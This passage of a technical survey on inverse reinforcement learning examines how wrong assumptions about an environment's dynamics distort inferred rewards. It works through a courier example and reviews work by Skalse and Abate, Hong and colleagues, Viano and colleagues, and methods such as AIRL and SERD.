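The median regret was 0 in every class, so a wrong list often changed nothing about the robot's route. The high mean in class B3 (2.059) comes from a few large failures. It is a rough figure, because the worst failure had a regret of 24.7, half of the class's total. These failures happen because the person's choice in B3 can be the worst option on the robot's list, and the robot then infers the opposite of what the person wants. In one case, the person had two bad routes to choose from and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list left out the rejected route and included shorter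 routes with less lava, so the robot concluded that the person wanted long routes through lava.

The same reversal can occur in the courier example. If the learner's map shows the gate open and leaves out the muddy path, the learner infers that the courier chose the longer of two dry paths. Adding the muddy path back to the map turns this into class B2. The learner still can't explain why the courier ignored the gate, but it can at least detect that the courier avoided the mud.

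The results for A1 and A2 mirror each other exactly, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. If the person would choose the same option from either list, swapping the real list with the robot's reverses the sign of the regret. The average regret is therefore zero if each pair of lists is as likely to occur one way round as the other. This average is little help in predicting the regret from a particular designer's mistakes, which probably go mostly in one direction. Missing options made the robot overconfident about the reward, while extra options made it underconfident.

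Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list when in doubt, because this makes the harmless class A2 more likely and B3 less likely. But it also makes B2 more likely, and their most realistic example belongs to B2. In that example, a person assumes that every route has to end at the goal, while the robot also considers routes that don't. The best route avoids the lava and never reaches the goal, so the person doesn't think of it and demonstrates a long route through some lava instead. The robot infers that the person rejected the better route, and its regret is 0.666, almost three times the average for B2.

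## How much a small error in the dynamics can cost

Suppose the courier's learner assumes a slip probability of 0.21 instead of the true 0.2. If it has the right features and knows the step weight, it infers a penalty of 4/0.21, or about 19.05 per slip, instead of 20. A 5% error in the probability causes an error of about 5% in the penalty.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that an arbitrarily small error in the transition function can leave the inferred reward far from the true one. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found assumptions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the expert. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics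 Mismatch*, proved a similar limit on how much reward a learner loses. These results are compatible because the three papers measure different kinds of error and let the learner choose from different sets of rewards.

### Rewards that agree only on average

Take the more flexible learner that gives each outcome of the short path its own reward, a for a dry trip and b for a slip. These still have to average −4, so a learner that assumes a slip probability of 0.21 needs

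0.79a + 0.21b = −4

One solution is a = 206 and b = −794, which predicts the courier's choices perfectly. But at the true slip probability, the same reward makes the short path worth

0.8 × 206 + 0.2 × (−794) = 6

If someone corrects the slip probability but the learner keeps this reward, it will take the muddy path on every trip and lose 2 units each time. The same can happen when the original error is smaller. With an assumed probability of 0.2001, the values a = 20,006 and b = −79,994 fit the courier's choices and again make the short path worth 6 at the true slip probability.

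More generally, the learner can infer from behaviour only the average reward over an action's possible outcomes, and rewards that agree on average under one transition function can disagree under another. If an action has two possible outcomes, the learner must choose two rewards. One equation makes their average under the assumed probabilities fit the expert's behaviour. A second equation can then set their average under the true probabilities to any value, provided the two sets of probabilities differ.

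Skalse and Abate (2023) had already shown, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when potential shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number can turn one into the other. Redistribution keeps the average reward of each action fixed. That average depends on the transition function, so the transition function determines which changes are harmless. Redistribution also allows any change to the reward for an outcome with probability 0. For example, a learner that assumes the courier never slips could assign slipping a reward of a million without changing its predictions.

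In a more natural example from the 2024 paper, an agent moves around a grid whose edges wrap around. The grid is slippery, so an attempt to move right takes the agent right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. Consider two rewards:

| Movement | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | +1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | +1 | +2 |
| Straight left | −1 | +1 |
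| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |

On the slippery grid, trying to move right earns 1 on average under either reward, trying to move left earns −1, and trying to move up or down earns 0, so an expert behaves identically under both. On a grid without slipping, the diagonal movements never happen, and the two rewards are exact opposites. A learner that believes the expert's grid isn't slippery will see the expert heading right and conclude that moving right is rewarded. If the true reward is B and the learner's own grid isn't slippery, acting on that conclusion earns the lowest possible reward.

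### A distance between rankings

To say how wrong such a reward is, Skalse and Abate need a measure that ignores harmless differences. Ordinary distance doesn't, and it also puts two tiny rewards with opposite signs close together, although they favour opposite policies. They use a distance called STARC, which takes three steps:

1. For each reward, find all the rewards that potential shaping and redistribution can turn it into, and pick the one with the smallest sum of squares.
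2. Rescale it so that the squares sum to 1.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

The distance between two rewards ranges from 0 to 1. It is 0 when they rank all policies in the same order and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. It is about 0.71 when the rewards are unrelated, so that knowing how one ranks policies helps very little in predicting how the other does.

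For example, the courier's true weights are −1 per step and −20 per slip, and the loop in the first example inferred +0.99 and −0.10. On the original field, the STARC distance between these rewards is 0, because the long path scores higher under both. On the field with the third path, which is ten steps longer than the short one, the distance is about 0.97 if we treat each trip as a single choice. The distance depends on the environment as well as the two rewards, so a learner can't assume that a value computed in one environment holds in another.

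The STARC distance also indicates how much harm optimising the wrong reward can do. If the distance is small, switching to a policy that the wrong reward prefers can lose only a small share of the range between the best and worst possible values, and if it is large, some such switch loses a large share. A large value of the older EPIC distance doesn't guarantee that such a switch exists. Skalse and Abate avoid EPIC because it doesn't ignore redistribution. Two rewards that differ only by redistribution can have an EPIC distance close to 1, although no expert's behaviour could distinguish them.

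### No guarantee below one half

Skalse and Abate call a model of the expert robust to a mistake, at tolerance ε, if every reward that fits the expert's behaviour is guaranteed to lie within ε of the true one. They prove in Theorem 5 that if the learner can infer any reward, this guarantee fails for every ε below 0.5, however small the error in the transition function. The theorem covers optimal, Boltzmann and causal entropy experts and assumes that the learner observes the expert's policy exactly.

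The figure of one half arises because certain pairs of rewards, such as A and B, produce the same expert behavior under one transition function but are nearly opposite under another. The distance between the two rewards is close to 1, so any reward the learner infers must be at least about 0.5 away from one of them, and that one could be the true reward.

The same problem arises if the learner has the discount factor slightly wrong. The bonuses in potential shaping cancel out only at the right discount factor, so any error in it, however small, has a large effect if the bonuses are large enough. A wrong temperature does no harm by this measure, because it only rescales the reward.

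These worst-case results show that some rewards that fit are bad, but not that a learner will choose one. On the courier's field, a gradient method that starts with a = b = 0 and assumes a slip probability of 0.21 would stop at a ≈ −4.73 and b ≈ −1.26. At the true slip probability, this reward makes the short path worth −4.03, which is almost exactly right. The learner would reach 206 and −794 only if something made it favor extreme values.

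Skalse and Abate's definition is also hard to satisfy for reasons unrelated to dynamics. They prove that no continuous model of behaviour, including the Boltzmann and causal entropy models, is robust to every small change in the observed policy. If we shrink any reward far enough, the expert's choices become almost random, and reversing the sign of the reward then barely changes them. Requiring all rewards to have the same overall size doesn't help, because shaping that has no effect on behaviour can make up most of that size. So even a learner with a perfect model of the dynamics fails to satisfy the definition if it has to estimate the expert's policy from a limited number of demonstrations.

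### Why the features matter

Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the rewards the learner can infer may restore robustness, but only if the restricted set contains the true reward. In the courier example, the original features restrict these rewards very effectively by giving a dry trip along the short path no reward or penalty, so a = 0. At an assumed slip probability of 0.21, the only solution is then b ≈ −19.05, and the short path's value at the true probability is −3.81 instead of −4.

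Suppose the courier also dislikes the short path itself, so that the true values are a = −3 and b = −8. The short path's average value is still −4, so the courier behaves as before. A learner whose features require a = 0 still infers about −19.05 per slip, and its prediction for the original field is still almost right. But if the mud dries up, the learner will take the short path, which has a true value of −3, instead of the long one, which has a value of −2. Even the correct slip probability wouldn't prevent this mistake, because the restriction that protected the learner from an error in the dynamics also leaves out a feature that matters to the courier.

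The designer can't avoid this trade-off just by ruling out rewards that depend on the outcome of an action. Rewards that depend only on the state and action can go as badly wrong as a and b did. In the formula for the rewards of this kind that fit a soft-optimal expert, the learner can pick any number ν(s) for each state, but it has to calculate the average over next states, E[ν(s′)], with its own transition function. If that function is wrong, so is the average, and multiplying ν by 1,000 multiplies the error by 1,000.

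Limiting the size of the rewards helps more. If a and b must both lie between −20 and 20, every solution at an assumed probability of 0.21 makes the short path worth between −4.30 and −3.80 in reality. The learner still prefers the long path by a wide margin. But this works only because the courier has a strong preference. If the two paths had been worth nearly the same to the courier, an error of 0.3 could have reversed the ranking.

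### A bound under stronger assumptions

Hong and colleagues describe the reward by parameters θ, such as the weights on the features, and measure the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters. They measure the error in the learner's model of the expert by the KL divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares how the expert acts with how the learner would expect the expert to act, given the true reward.

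They first construct a worst case. Suppose an expert chooses a number between 0 and 1. The reward parameter also lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes higher numbers more attractive. The learner sees one choice, close to 1, and infers a parameter close to 1. But when this expert's parameter is below 0.001, it is a billion times more likely than the learner thinks to choose a number within a tiny interval around the observed one. If the interval is narrow enough, this difference hardly affects the expert's overall behaviour, so the learner's model is almost perfect. Yet a parameter near 0 best explains the observed choice.

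Hong and colleagues prove that someone could construct such an expert for any set of demonstrations with continuous actions. They consider this unlikely to matter in practice, since the quirk has to coincide exactly with the recorded actions. To exclude such cases, they make two assumptions. First, a single reward explains the demonstrations best. Second, the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. Roughly, this means that raising a reward can't make an action less popular and then more popular again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under these assumptions,

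average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × (average KL divergence)

The average on the right is over the states that the expert visits, so errors about places the expert never goes don't count.

If the expert plans with one transition function and the learner assumes another, the divergence has its own limit:

average KL divergence ≤ 2|A| Rmax Δ / (1−γ)²

Here |A| is the number of actions, Rmax is the largest possible reward, and Δ is the largest difference between the two transition functions for any state and action, where the difference is summed over all next states. Hong and colleagues present this as a result about experts with false beliefs about the world, but the formula doesn't depend on which of the two transition functions is wrong. Combining the inequalities gives a limit on the squared error that is proportional to Δ, so the limit on the error itself is proportional to the square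 root of Δ. Making the dynamics 100 times more accurate therefore lowers that limit only by a factor of 10.

The courier's slip penalty meets both assumptions if the learner knows the step weight and the designer knows roughly how large the penalty is. If the penalty lies between 10 and 30 and the assumed slip probability is 0.21, the divergence is about 0.002 and c is about 0.0006. The bound on the error in the penalty is then about 2.6, and the actual error is 0.95. The bound is useful only if the designer already knows a good deal about the reward. At very high penalties the courier almost never takes the short path, so further increases hardly change its behaviour and c falls almost to zero. If the penalty could lie anywhere between 0 and 100, the bound therefore rises to about 4,000.

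### What the experiments could detect

Hong and colleagues tested their prediction in three small gridworlds with lava, a distant goal and a nearer waypoint. The waypoint was worth 1, and the learner had to infer how much more the goal was worth. Each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction, but the simulated expert believed the chance was lower. The more it underestimated this risk, the more it favoured the distant goal over the safer waypoint. The learner assumed that the expert knew the true risk, and its error in the inferred reward grew steadily as the expert's belief became less accurate. The KL divergence predicted this error better than the gap between the believed and true risk did. In one gridworld the reward error rose especially fast, and so did the divergence.

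They found a similar pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The simulated expert was wrong about how much a given engine power would accelerate the craft, and the learner had to infer where the pad was.

To test this with human data, the researchers recorded ten people playing a simplified version of the game and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then gave the learner a series of models of the player, ranging from a nearly optimal one to the imitation policy. The learner inferred the pad's position more accurately as the model became more like the human players.

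These results are encouraging, but the tests couldn't have revealed the problem that Skalse and Abate describe. The learner inferred only one number in each experiment, so it couldn't balance an error in one reward against an error in another. In the human experiment, the final model was the policy that generated the data, so it was bound to do well. The useful finding is that the reward improved gradually as the model approached that policy. In practice, designers don't know the correct model in advance, and their changes may not move directly towards it.

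Skalse and Abate criticise the theory on other grounds. They argue that the assumption of a single best reward fails in most real problems, that two rewards can have similar parameters but rank policies in opposite orders, and that the curvature condition is hard to interpret. Hong and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They give a simple navigation problem that violates the condition and warn that relying on the bound where it doesn't apply could lead to very bad inferences without anyone noticing.

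### Copying the expert's accidents

Viano and colleagues ask how much reward a learner loses when the expert has the same true reward but acts under a different transition function. The learner uses maximum causal entropy IRL to find a policy that visits each state as often as the expert did, but it calculates those visits with its own transition function. They compare this learner with one whose expert demonstrated under the learner's own transition function.

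The reward here depends only on the state. Rewarding particular actions would make little sense, because the action that reaches a goal in one world may not reach it in another. Let d be the largest difference between the two transition functions, measured in the same way as Δ. It can't exceed 2. Then

value gap ≤ γ Rmax d / (1−γ)²

Because the reward depends only on the states, a learner that visits each state as often as the expert does gets the same reward. The value gap is therefore the difference between the rewards an optimal expert can get in the two worlds. An existing theorem bounds this difference.

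Viano and colleagues illustrate the loss with a three-state example. The agent starts in a neutral state and chooses between two actions. The first leads to a good state and the second to a bad state, and from then on the agent receives a reward of +1 at every step in the good state or −1 at every step in the bad one. Both actions always work in the learner's world, but in the expert's world the first action has some probability of leading to the bad state instead.

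Let the failure rate be 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The expert always chooses the first action and ends up in the bad state 10% of the time. In the learner's world nothing ever goes wrong, so the only way to match these visits is to choose the bad state deliberately on 10% of attempts. The good state is worth 0.9/(1−0.9) = 9 and the bad state −9, so the learner earns

0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−9) = 7.2

It loses 1.8 of a possible 9 because it has copied the expert's accidents as if the expert had chosen them.

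The mismatch d is 0.2, since the failure takes 0.1 from the probability of one outcome and adds it to the other. The general bound is therefore 0.9 × 0.2/0.01 = 18. The best and worst policies also differ by 18, so the bound is uninformative in this case. Viano and colleagues call their bound tight, and the loss in their example is proportional to d, but that loss is smaller than the bound by a factor of 1/(1−γ), which is 10 here.

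The bound is closer to the actual loss when the same risk recurs at every step. Suppose the agent starts in the good state, and at each step the expert has a 1% chance of falling into the bad state permanently. The learner can stay in the good state indefinitely, but it copies the expert by choosing to leave 1% of the time. It loses about 1.65, compared with a bound of 1.8. So the bound can't be much lower in general, although it may be far too high for a particular task.

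The bound also depends on two conditions. First, the expert must be optimal. For a soft-optimal expert, Viano and colleagues add a term that grows with the square root of d, and this term alone is about 1,100 in the three-state example. Second, the learner must be able to match the expert's visits exactly, which may be impossible. If the expert's actions always work and the learner's fail 10% of the time, the learner can't reach the good state as often as the expert did. Viano and colleagues' test for whether a match exists checks only whether a set of linear equations has a solution, so it can pass when no match is possible. Here the equations do have a solution, but it requires choosing the first action with probability 111% and the second with probability −11%, which no policy can do.

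This failure to match does no harm in the example, because the learner gets closest by always choosing the first action, which is optimal. A learner that is steadier than its expert can lose more by copying it than a less steady one can.

### A wrong reward or a wrong policy

The bounds of Hong and colleagues and of Viano and colleagues therefore don't contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem:

| | What counts as error | What limits the learner | Effect of a small error in the dynamics |
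|---|---|---|---|
| Skalse and Abate | Difference in how two rewards rank policies | Nothing | STARC distance can be 0.5 or more |
| Hong and colleagues | Squared distance between reward parameters | One best reward, and enough curvature | At most proportional |
| Viano and colleagues | True reward lost in one environment | It must match an optimal expert's visits to each state | At most proportional |

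A learner can infer a reward that is accurate by one measure and still perform badly. In the three-state example, the learner infers that the good state is better than the bad one by about 0.24 per step, when the true difference is 2. This reward still ranks every policy correctly, so its STARC distance from the truth is 0. The loss of 1.8 comes entirely from copying the expert's proportions. If the learner instead optimized the inferred reward, it would always choose the good state and lose nothing.

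By contrast, the courier's learner with a = 206 and b = −794 prefers the long path and loses no reward as long as it keeps assuming a slip probability of 0.21 on the original field. But at the true slip probability, its reward has the largest possible STARC distance from the true reward, and the learner fails as soon as someone corrects the probability.

The right measure depends on what the reward is for. Someone who wants a robot to repeat a task in one known environment needs to know how much reward the robot will lose there. Someone who wants to find out what a person values, or to use the reward in new places, needs a guarantee about the reward itself. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that the standard models can't guarantee that a learned reward will work in a new environment. Hong and colleagues'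 bound doesn't provide that guarantee either. They don't try to bound the loss of reward because a new environment can magnify even a small error in the parameters.

### Training against an opponent

Viano and colleagues also propose a remedy for copied accidents, and Skalse and Abate cite it as an example of the more robust algorithms that IRL needs. During training, an opponent takes control of the learner some of the time and makes the worst available move. The opponent stands in for whatever went wrong in the expert's world. The method repeats these steps:

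1. Start with a guess at the reward for each state.
2. Find the learner's best policy, with a bonus for randomness, given that the opponent will take control with a fixed probability at each step. Find the opponent's most harmful policy at the same time.
3. Calculate how often the two together visit each state.
4. Compare these visits with the expert's, adjust the reward to reduce the difference, and return to step 2.

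When training ends, the learner keeps its own policy and discards the opponent's. The method needs only the learner's transition function and a record of the states the expert visited.

In the three-state example, suppose the opponent takes control 10% of the time and always moves to the bad state. This accounts for all of the expert's visits there, so the learner can choose the good state whenever it is in control. Once the opponent is gone, the learner earns the full 9. If the opponent takes control only 5% of the time, the learner has to make the remaining visits itself. It chooses the bad state about 5.3% of the time when in control and loses about 0.95, roughly half what it lost without an opponent.

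The method has a weaker general guarantee than ordinary IRL. Its bound has an extra term that grows with the opponent's strength. In this example the bound rises from 18 to 38, although no policy could lose more than 18. Support for the method therefore comes from specific examples and experiments.

Viano and colleagues ran most of their experiments in four gridworlds and a version of Objectworld, the grid of coloured objects. Each move had some chance of sending the agent to a random cell, which they varied from 0 to 20% for the expert and from 0 to 10% for the learner. They also tried opponents that took control between 5% and 20% of the time. As the expert's world became noisier than the learner's, ordinary IRL did steadily worse, while the robust method stayed much closer to a policy trained on the true reward. A variant for continuous movement also did better than its ordinary counterpart.

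When the expert's world had little noise, the robust method sometimes did slightly worse than ordinary IRL. Viano and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, a known drawback of robust training. An agent that expects to lose control avoids any place where one bad move would lose a lot of reward, even if its movements are reliable.

Their main comparison probably overstates the robust method's benefit, because it shows the method at the opponent strength that worked best. They identified that strength by scoring the policies with the true reward, which a real user wouldn't have. They found that performance declined in proportion to the mismatch when the opponent was too weak, as in ordinary IRL, but that too strong an opponent did only slight harm, so a designer who has to guess is probably better off choosing one that is too strong.

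Viano and colleagues recommend using a rough estimate of the expert's transition function to set the opponent's share of control to half the mismatch d. For the courier, an error of 0.01 in the slip probability makes d equal to 0.02, so the opponent would take control 1% of the time. But d measures the mismatch where it is largest, and the opponent can intervene everywhere, so a learner that is wrong only about the muddy path will also train for accidents on the dry one.

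## Estimating the dynamics from data

If a wrong transition function leads to a wrong reward, the obvious remedy is to learn the transition function from data. We assume from here on that the expert knows the true dynamics and the learner doesn't. Demonstrations are a natural source of data because they record what happened after each of the expert's actions. But experts tend to avoid the states the learner most needs to know about, so demonstrations often contain little data about them.

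In 100 trips, the courier takes the short path about 12 times and slips about twice. The learner has to estimate the slip probability from those 12 trips. If it knows that a step costs 1, it then divides 4 by its estimate to get D, the cost of a slip. Luck has a large effect on the answer:

| Slips in 12 short trips | Chance of this happening | Estimated slip probability | Inferred D |
|---|---|---|---|
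| 0 | 7% | 0 | No value fits |
| 1 | 21% | 0.08 | 48 |
| 2 | 28% | 0.17 | 24 |
| 3 | 24% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 4 | 13% | 0.33 | 12 |
| 5 or more | 7% | 0.42 or more | 9.6 or less |

To estimate the slip probability with a standard error of 0.02, the learner needs to observe about 400 trips along the short path, and so about 3,400 trips in all. A stronger preference against slipping makes short-path trips even rarer. If the penalty for a slip were 40, the courier would take the short path about once in 400 trips and slip about once in 2,000.

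*Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics in Inverse Reinforcement Learning Problems* (Herman, 2020) gives a household example. A person shows a new robot how to carry things to the couch and avoids the carpet because the robot moves slowly on it. The robot never sees anyone cross the carpet. If it assumes it moves equally fast everywhere, it concludes that the person wants it to stay close to the walls or windows.

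### Counting transitions

The simplest method counts how often each action led to each next state and divides by the number of attempts. Syed and Schapire use these counts only for state-action pairs that the expert tried often, and assume that every other pair leads to a "dead state" that the agent can never leave. Because the expert rarely took those other actions, this assumption hardly changes the estimated value of the expert's own policy, and it keeps the learner to actions that the expert tried often.

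They sketch a proof that this model adds only O(ε) to the error in their guarantee, given enough demonstrations. Apart from a constant and a smaller second term, the number required is

(|S|³|A| / 8ε³) × ln( |S|³|A| / δε )

where |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions and δ the acceptable probability of failure. With 100 states, 4 actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 10 billion demonstrations. A real task may need far fewer, since the formula covers the worst case. But when the dynamics were known, the requirement depended on the number of features and not on the number of states, and counting gives up that advantage.

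On the courier's field, 12 attempts are far too few to trust, so the learner treats the short path as a dead end and takes the long path, which is the best policy. However, the dead state explains the courier's detours whatever the penalty for a slip, so the learner can't infer anything about mud. Syed and Schapire's guarantee covers the value of the learner's policy but not the reward the learner infers. *Reward Compatibility* (2025), which traces the theory of unknown dynamics back to their work and to a 2005 paper by Abbeel and Ng, draws the same distinction for learners that can explore, between apprenticeship learning, which aims to imitate the expert, and IRL, which aims to recover a reward.

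### Sharing parts between transitions

A learner needs less data if several transitions depend on the same parameter. Suppose the courier slips because its footing is unsteady, and it also stumbles at one point on the long path, harmlessly but with the same probability. Every trip then provides evidence about the slip probability, and the standard error after 100 trips is about 0.04 instead of about 0.115.

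Bogert (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Applications*, develops this idea for robots that watch other robots. Each action has one intended next state, and the robot reaches it only if all the components involved work:

T(intended state | s, a) = product of the success probabilities of the components

A wheeled robot, for example, needs its left wheel, right wheel, navigation system and a floor that isn't slippery to move forward one metre. The learner must know in advance which components each action uses. It can then estimate their reliability where it can see the robot and use those estimates where it can't.

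The observations determine only the product of the components' success probabilities. If an action depends on two wheels and succeeds 81% of the time, each wheel might work 90% of the time, or one might always work and the other 81% of the time. Bogert chooses the probabilities with the highest entropy that fit the observations, here 90% for each wheel. If only one wheel is damaged, these estimates are wrong, and the learner can correct them only by observing actions that use the wheels differently.

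A second step is to estimate where the robot ends up after a failure. Bogert lists several possibilities, such as staying put or moving to a random nearby state, and picks the one that makes the observed failures most probable. In the experiments, this was always staying put, because a slow robot usually failed by not reaching the next state in time.

In those experiments, a robot had to slip past two patrolling robots after watching part of their route. One patroller had a damaged left wheel, and in simulation the learner assigned that wheel a significantly lower success probability than the right one. The thesis lists both wheels as components of every movement. Data described that way couldn't distinguish one wheel from the other, so the experiment presumably used a finer list. A standard method that estimated each transition separately failed to produce a plan in time in every run where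 part of the route was hidden, and in 90% of the others.

The evidence from physical robots is limited. With the damaged wheel, the intruder succeeded in 6 of 10 runs when it learned the dynamics, 5 of 10 when it assumed a fixed success rate of 0.9, and 4 of 10 when it acted at random. Sharing can also do harm if the designer links things that differ. Herman's robot misreads the detour around the carpet because it assumes the carpet and the bare floor have the same dynamics.

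### Doing without a model

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid estimating transition probabilities at all. Their method looks for a distribution over trajectories that matches the expert's feature totals and otherwise stays as close as possible to the behaviour of some baseline policy. The solution is

P(τ) ∝ Q(τ) × exp( w · f(τ) )

where f(τ) is the discounted feature total of trajectory τ and Q(τ) is its probability under the baseline policy. To find the weights, the learner needs the average features under P. It estimates them from sampled trajectories, which any known policy can generate, by giving each sample the weight

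(baseline probability of its actions ÷ sampling policy's probability of its actions) × exp( w · f(τ) )

Q(τ) and the probability of drawing the sample both include the probability of every transition in the trajectory. These transition probabilities cancel, so the learner doesn't need to know them. *Guided Cost Learning* relies on the same cancellation. But this approach requires running the sampling policy in the real environment or an accurate simulator.

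Boularias and colleagues compared their model-free method with a maximum entropy learner that estimated the dynamics from the same samples. They scored each inferred reward by planning with the true dynamics, so an error in the estimated dynamics couldn't cancel an error in the reward. On a simulated racetrack, both methods did nearly as well as the expert. The maximum entropy learner had an advantage there because it already knew the possible outcomes of each action and had to estimate only a success probability. On a grid of 50 by 50 cells, the reward it inferred missed the goal entirely, and the resulting policy earned nothing on average. The model-free method inferred a reward similar to the expert's from 10 demonstrations and only 10 sampled trajectories. It also learned a reward for tossing a ball into a cup, a task whose dynamics are hard to model. With 1,000 sampled trajectories,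 the resulting policy succeeded every time.

The method shares a flaw with the 2008 version of maximum entropy IRL, because it applies the exponential to whole trajectories, including outcomes that depend on luck. Suppose the baseline courier takes each path half the time and the learner has unlimited data. The real and baseline couriers both slip on 20% of their short trips, because neither can control whether it slips. The learner can therefore match the slips without a mud weight, and it infers weights of exactly 0 per slip and +1 per extra step. Fixing the step weight at −1 raises the inferred penalty per slip only to about 2.2. The flaw had little effect in the gridworld, probably because a single failed move there rarely matters much.

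Another approach uses the fact that the value of an action is linear in the reward weights:

Q(s, a) = w · μ(s, a)

Here μ(s, a) contains the feature totals that the expert collects on average after taking action a in state s. In 2012, Klein, Geist and colleagues treated IRL as a classification problem in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification*. Their learner estimates μ, then looks for weights that give the expert's action the highest score in each recorded state. It never has to solve the decision process. They prove that the expert is nearly optimal under the resulting reward if the classifier makes few mistakes and the estimates of μ are accurate for every action.

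Recorded trips provide good estimates only for the actions the expert took. If no other data exist, Klein and colleagues suggest assuming that a different action just delays the expert's by one step, which multiplies its feature totals by γ. This assumption works badly for a courier that always takes the long path. With γ = 0.9, the learner gives the short path 90% of the long path's extra steps and no slips. The long path can then score higher only if extra steps have a positive weight, so the learned reward again implies that the courier likes walking. A follow-up, *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning* (Klein, Piot and colleagues, 2013), also works from the expert's transitions alone and needs heuristics to do so.

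*Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments* (Tossou and Dimitrakakis, 2013) fills the same gap with features of the value function. Its learner fits a value function in which the value at each recorded step equals the reward plus the discounted value at the next step. The features extend this function to actions the expert didn't take. The learner then picks the reward weights that make the recorded actions most probable, an optimization problem with no local maxima below the global one. A simpler variant fits the value function directly to the recorded actions, without estimating a reward.

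In blackjack, the variant with a reward did better than all the rival methods, even though they were given the dynamics. On a 32-by-32 grid, the only competitive rival was FIRL, which builds its own features, and the simpler variant beat it when demonstrations were scarce. In noughts and crosses, both variants did better than the expert against an opponent that moved at random.

All these tests took place in the environment where the expert had acted. A good value function is enough there, but not in other environments. For example, the courier's value function gives the short path a value of −4, but doesn't separate the probability of a slip from the penalty for one. If half the mud dries up, the learner needs both numbers to calculate the new value.

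### Experimenting in the environment

A learner that can act for itself doesn't have to wait for the courier to take the muddy path. It can walk the path 400 times, slipping about 80 times, and estimate the slip probability as accurately as it would by watching the courier's 3,400 trips. But the learner may not slip as often as the courier does. If it is steadier, it will underestimate the courier's slip probability and infer too high a cost for slipping.

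Adversarial IRL (AIRL), one of the methods tested on the walking robots, uses experiments without building a model of the dynamics. It trains a network, the discriminator, to distinguish the learner's transitions from the expert's. The discriminator doesn't need a dynamics model because the environment generates the next state in both sets of data, so the transition probabilities cancel, as they do in relative entropy IRL. The discriminator's score is the reward for training the policy.

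At the end of training, if the policy matches a soft-optimal expert, the best score for a transition is log π(a | s), the logarithm of the expert's action probability. Used directly as a reward, this score would transfer badly. It rewards the actions that were right under the old dynamics, and those actions may lead somewhere else under new ones. AIRL therefore divides the score into two parts:

g(s) + γ h(s′) − h(s)

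The function g is a reward that depends only on the state, and h takes care of potential shaping. If every action has a single certain outcome and the true reward also depends only on the state, then

log π(a | s) = R(s) + γ V(s′) − V(s)

where V is the soft value function. The true reward and V fit the two parts exactly. Under a further condition on how the states connect, no other reward fits, apart from adding a constant. The learner can then discard h and plan with g under different dynamics.

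This promise fails when outcomes are random, as the courier's field shows. Stepping onto the short path must get the same score whether or not the courier slips, because the score depends only on the choice. So h must be equal for the muddy and dry outcomes. Both outcomes lead to the goal with certainty, so g must be equal for them too. The learner infers that the short path is 2 worse than the long one and that mud makes no difference, so it would keep avoiding the short path after the mud dried. The true reward is not among those that fit the discriminator's best score.

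Another way to get transferable rewards is to change the environment in which the expert acts. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents methods for choosing the dynamics under which to observe the expert. One version chooses the whole sequence of environments in advance, for when the expert has little time or each environment is expensive to set up. It builds the list one environment at a time, adding whichever would give the most information about the reward weights beyond what the environments already on the list provide.

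To do this without any demonstrations, the method calculates the information as if all the reward weights were zero. For the courier, this means assuming it takes each path half the time on any field. If the first field has a slip probability of 0.2, the method chooses a second field where the courier always slips over one where it slips 10% of the time, because always slipping gives a more distinctive mix of steps and slips. But the real courier would avoid a path where it always slips, taking it only about once in 66 million trips. Its choices would show that mud is bad but almost nothing about how bad. A learner that chose the second field after seeing some trips across the first could avoid this mistake.

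### Fitting the reward and the dynamics together

Counting uses the outcomes of the expert's actions to estimate the dynamics, but the choice of actions is evidence too. An expert who knows the dynamics and walks a long way around a carpet has probably noticed something about the carpet. Herman and colleagues build on this in a method called SERD, short for "simultaneous estimation of rewards and dynamics". It searches for the reward weights and transition probabilities that together maximise

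log-likelihood = Σ [ log π(a | s) + log T(s′ | s, a) ]

The sum runs over every recorded step. Counting maximises only the second term. The first term depends on both the reward and the dynamics, because the expert used both to choose actions.

The learner climbs this function by gradient ascent. The derivative of the second term is simple. For the first, Herman and colleagues use the causal entropy model, in which log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). If ∂ stands for the derivative with respect to one unknown number, then

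∂ log π(a | s) = ∂Q(s, a) − Σ π(a′ | s) ∂Q(s, a′)

A change in a parameter therefore makes an action more probable if it raises that action's value by more than the average over all actions. The change in value has three sources:

∂Q(s, a) = ∂R(s, a) + γ Σ ∂T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) Σ π(a′ | s′) ∂Q(s′, a′)

The first is a change in the immediate reward. The second is a change in where the action leads, which matters only if some next states are worth more than others. The third is the effect of changes at later steps. Because ∂Q appears on both sides, the learner starts from any guess and applies the formula repeatedly. Herman and colleagues prove that each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to the correct ∂Q. With γ = 0.99, reducing the error tenfold can take about 230 passes.

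The full procedure is:

1. Estimate the dynamics by counting, and start with random reward weights.
2. Compute the soft values and the policy for the current reward and dynamics.
3. Compute ∂Q for every reward weight and every transition parameter.
4. Move all of them a small step up the gradient, and return to step 2 until the likelihood stops rising.

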